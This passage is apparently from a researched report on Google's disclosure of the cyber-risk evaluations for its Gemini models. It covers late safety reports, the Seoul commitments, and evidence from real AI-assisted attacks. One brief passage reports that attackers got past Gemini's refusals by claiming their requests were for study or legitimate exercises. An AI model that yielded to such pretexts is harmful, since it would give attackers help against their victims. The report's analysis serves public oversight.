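| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.0 | Reached | Not reached | Summary without scores |
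| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3.1 | Not stated | Not reached | Summary without scores |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | July 2026 | – | No finding found | No finding found | Results on finding software flaws |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | – | No finding found | No finding found | None found |

Google has published less evidence with each generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model has stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro but still doesn't provide enough uplift to reach the CCL. It omits how many challenges the model solved in either set, and for more detail it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which came out three months before the newer model. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained about the lack of detail. The missing scores matter more than they would have a year earlier, because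 Google's models had already solved nearly all of the first set and Google had said it hoped to publish more about the second.

The card does contain one useful finding about cost. Google also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power per question. When Google accounted for that cost, the model did considerably worse in this mode than without it. Even with a lot of computing power, the mode didn't appear to make the model more capable. Cost is relevant to uplift because an attacker has to pay for the AI too, but the solve rates Google published for earlier models didn't account for it.

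Google assessed its next model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, partly by comparing it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) argues that the new model's abilities are not materially greater in the areas that the FSF covers, so it is also unlikely to reach any CCL. Google then ran additional cyber tests and concluded that the model was below the cyber CCL. The card mentions that earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold but doesn't say whether 3.5 Flash did.

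Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is a harder case because defenders need its skill at finding vulnerabilities, but so do attackers, who have to find a flaw before they can exploit it. According to Security Affairs' *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*, Google made the model by training 3.5 Flash further to find and fix vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the Cyber model found 55 confirmed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, compared with 47 for the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

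There appears to be no public finding on whether 3.5 Flash Cyber reached the alert threshold or the CCL. The result for 3.5 Flash doesn't answer this, because Google gave 3.5 Flash Cyber extra training specifically to improve a cyber skill. McCann (2026) reported in *Google Previews Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that Google is at first offering the model only to governments and trusted partners. Under version 3.1, Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers if its governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google hasn't said whether it used this exception.

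Google continued to work on safeguards. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Gemini 3.6 Flash, released at the same time as Flash Cyber, has stronger protection against misuse for CBRN and offensive cyber purposes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* also mentions recently strengthened mitigations, but lists resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as something the company is still working on.

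Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. A week later, no model card or safety report for the model appeared to be public, so it isn't known whether it has reached the alert threshold or the CCL. At the end of July, Google DeepMind's FSF page still listed only one full safety report, the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

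## How did outsiders judge the disclosure, and what have AI-assisted attacks shown since?

Most public criticism was about when Google published its safety results and who had helped with the tests. The cyber alert drew very little comment.

### Five weeks without the cyber result

Google released the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the version that passed the alert threshold, on 25 March 2025. Paying subscribers and developers got it first, and free users followed four days later, according to 9to5Google.

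| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google published | Cyber finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | The model, without a safety report | None |
| 16 April | 22 | First model card | None |
| 28 April | 34 | Expanded model card | Alert threshold reached, apparently its first appearance |
| 9 May | 45 | Model card covering the May version | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| 17 June | 84 | Technical report, on the day of general availability | Both findings repeated (July edition) |

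In the first card, Google listed Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) evaluations among the kinds of tests it ran, but gave no results from them. It promised reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". The promise is missing from the 9 May edition, and more than a year later Google's FSF page still listed only one full report.

Google published the detailed results on 28 April, when, as TIME reported, it replaced the short card with a 17-page one. The technical report followed in June. Tulsee Doshi, a product director for Gemini, linked to it in *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (2025), her announcement that the model was generally available.

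Google hasn't said publicly when it learned that the model had passed the alert threshold. In the April card, it wrote that it had held its evaluations "prior to release", which could mean before the March release or only before the April preview. It removed those words from the May card. Either Google knew in March and kept the result to itself for a month while the public used the model, or it released its strongest model before it had finished testing it for severe risks.

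Google found that the model was below every CCL, and under its own rules an alert doesn't prevent a release, so neither possibility means that it released a model it considered dangerous. But for five weeks, outsiders couldn't check Google's finding.

### Which promise did Google break?

Google had made several promises about safety reporting. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) traces the first to a White House meeting in July 2023, where Google and other companies pledged to publish reports on major new models, including tests for dangerous capabilities. Google accepted a similar G7 code of conduct that October. In May 2024 it signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

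Google's first defence was that the March model was experimental. Doshi told TechCrunch on 3 April that such releases were limited and meant to gather feedback, and that Google would publish a model card when the model went into production. But Google had by then offered the model to all of its free users, which makes it hard to call the release limited.

On 29 August, in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), a group of British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI is a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The press counted 60 signatories, and the letter's page now lists 63. The signatories argued that a model counts as deployed if anyone can use it, whatever its maker calls it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timeline for its safety reports, and state which governments and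 outside groups test each model and when.

Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. In a statement reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), it added that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and other outside testers check its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

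The charge of late publication is weaker than it looks, because the promise to "publicly report" a model's capabilities set no deadline and Google did eventually report them. Still, most people would expect a safety report in time to be useful, and a company that wanted two extra months to publish could have said so when it signed.

The companies that made commitments in Seoul also promised to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it tested the model internally before release, and "as appropriate" gives it wide discretion over outside evaluations. Even PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* claims only that Google violated the spirit of this promise.

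The parliamentarians had a better case on commitment VIII, and here they were right. It has companies explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so Google could have complied by saying that none did. When Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, Google didn't answer, and it took until August to say that AISI had. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold some sensitive information, but Google gave TIME the testers' names with no apparent difficulty.

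Google wasn't unusually slow to publish by industry standards. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI released Grok 4 in July but dated its model card 20 August. The director of PauseAI UK told TIME that his group had singled out Google partly because DeepMind is based in London.

### How reviewers rated the content

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the first card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he suspected Google either had not finished its tests or was holding back results until a full release. The Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

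Bankston also objected to Google's plan to publish a full safety report only "once per model family". He worried that Google might then release versions tailored for coding or cybersecurity without separate results, even though fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably. This was a good prediction, since Google appears to have published no CCL finding for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

The expanded card got a better reception. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared what seven AI companies had published about dangerous capabilities. It found a "high level of detail" in Google's and Anthropic's cyber sections, moderate detail in OpenAI's section for its o3 model, minimal detail from Meta, and no cyber evaluations from the other three.

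The institute also credited Google for making its cyber tests public, though only the older hacking exercises are public. Outsiders still can't rerun the key skills challenges, which are private and matter most for the alert.

Google did worst on outside testing. The institute counted half a page on external evaluations in Google's card, compared with two pages from Anthropic and five from OpenAI. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, it published safety results at launch, a clear improvement, but it still didn't name its outside testers. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog criticized this omission, arguing that publicly named testers could at least confirm the company's account.

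In a later edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold, without commenting on what this meant. It also gave the number of key skills challenges as 8, although Google had reported results for 48. The parliamentarians didn't mention the alert, and TIME mentioned the model's hacking abilities in only part of a sentence. The public argument was mostly about the document's date, even though Google had warned that its product might soon make serious cyberattacks ten times cheaper.

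### What attackers have done with AI

Records of real attacks could in principle show whether AI has made such attacks much cheaper, but so far they mostly show only that attackers use AI.

The broadest account is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025). It reports that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China were using Gemini at every stage of their operations, from researching targets to stealing data. One China-linked group got help with systems it didn't know well. Google compared this with its findings from January, when hackers had mainly used Gemini to work faster and hadn't gained new abilities.

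The team did report one change, the discovery of malicious software that calls on a language model while it runs. Three of the five examples it listed had appeared in real operations. A Russian state-backed group used one against Ukraine to generate commands for collecting documents. That program relied on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so no safeguard on Gemini would have stopped it. Another program used Gemini to rewrite its own code, but it was still experimental and couldn't break into anything.

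None of this evidence includes an estimate of the money or time AI saved attackers. In one case, using AI probably made the attackers' work more expensive. An Iranian group pasted into Gemini a script containing the address of its own control server and an encryption key, and Google used the information to disrupt the campaign.

Some attackers got past Gemini's refusals by saying their requests were for study or a legitimate exercise. Google says it has since strengthened the model and its filters. The problem will remain because Google wants the model to help students, and a spy can ask the same question for harmful purposes.

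In 2026, Google reported finding, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

AI help with finding an unknown flaw is more worrying than help with phishing emails. The search is one of the most expensive parts of an attack, and if AI shortened it, AI made it cheaper. But Google's announcement doesn't include how long the work took or how much of it AI did, and the word "believe" leaves some doubt about whether AI was involved at all.

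The case that comes closest to evidence about cost involves another company's model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to target about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

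If those shares of the work were also shares of the cost, and the AI's labour were free, the attacks would have cost a tenth to a fifth as much as before. Both assumptions are generous, because the estimate leaves out what the group spent building the system around the model, and the hours people saved may not have been the expensive ones. The AI also sometimes reported finding login details that didn't work, so someone had to check its results. A large saving is plausible, but Anthropic didn't measure it.

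In a 2026 test, a Gemini model also entered the systems of real companies. This is some evidence of what such models can do, but little evidence of what an attacker would save by using one.

These records come from the companies whose products attackers misuse, which can report only what they detect. Hackers who run an open model on their own machines are much harder to see. Investigators notice AI when it leaves obvious traces, but an attack that involved AI might have succeeded just as cheaply without it. Showing a cost reduction would require comparing similar attacks with and without AI, and none of these reports makes that comparison.

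### Where other developers draw the line

OpenAI has gone further than Google in classifying its own models. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, and Google announced that Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed the alert threshold but not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL). In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the more severe "Critical" level.

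The two companies define their levels differently, and a company that applies a label as a precaution will do so earlier than one that waits until it's convinced. The labels alone therefore don't show that OpenAI's models were more dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers that includes Google, found in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that most of its members' frameworks contain versions of the same two thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out whole attacks without human help.

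Google fits this consensus less well than one might expect. It was arguably ahead of its peers in version 2.0 of its framework, where the uplift level concerned fairly well-resourced groups. The Forum says most frameworks neglect these groups, even though they may be able to do the greatest harm. But in September 2025 Google dropped its separate level for autonomous attacks, and five months later the Forum reported general agreement that full automation is a critical step.

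The Forum also acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of "significant" help, so developers have to use judgment and their results are hard to compare. It suggested that the industry agree on one. Google had just removed its own numerical standard, a tenfold reduction in cost.

Independent tests avoid some of these problems because one evaluator can give the same task to models from different companies. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The network had no active defenders, so the result may not apply to a well-protected company. It is still more informative than a score on separate hacking exercises, because the model had to link the stages itself. Gemini 3 Pro had completed none of Google's own end-to-end challenges in November, but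 those challenges are different, so the scores can't be compared directly.

### Will defenders keep up?

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws and fix them. Google relies on this when it recommends only moderate protection against theft for models at the cyber CCL.

Pessimists expect that defenders won't keep up as attacks become easier. An organisation has to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works, and many organisations install updates slowly or never. The Forum warns that autonomous systems could attack many targets at once, around the clock, and overwhelm their defenders. Google's threat team also describes a growing underground market in AI tools that give low-skilled criminals abilities they would otherwise lack. This is decent evidence that more people can carry out attacks, but it doesn't establish that more attacks succeed.

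Optimists point out that software makers can search their products for vulnerabilities before attackers do, because they have the source code and AI companies can give them the best models first. Google's Big Sleep looks for vulnerabilities, and its CodeMender repairs them automatically. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found real flaws in Chrome, a widely used browser, which is good evidence of defensive ability. That evidence doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers would have found, or how quickly the repairs reached users.

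A simple model with invented numbers suggests that both sides could be right at different times. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same probability *p* of finding any one of them, independently. If defenders repair everything they find, the number of flaws attackers can still use is on average

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Attackers have 9 usable flaws when both sides are poor at finding flaws, with *p* at 0.1, and 25 when *p* rises to 0.5. At 0.9 the number falls back to 9, because defenders have already repaired nearly everything that attackers find. Equal improvement on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

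This assumes that every user installs every repair. If only half of them do, the last factor becomes (1 − *p*/2), and the average number of flaws that work against a given user rises from 9.5 to 37.5 and then to 49.5, so attackers keep gaining as the tools improve. Big Sleep and CodeMender help software makers find and repair flaws, but a hospital or water company that runs old software still has to install the repairs.
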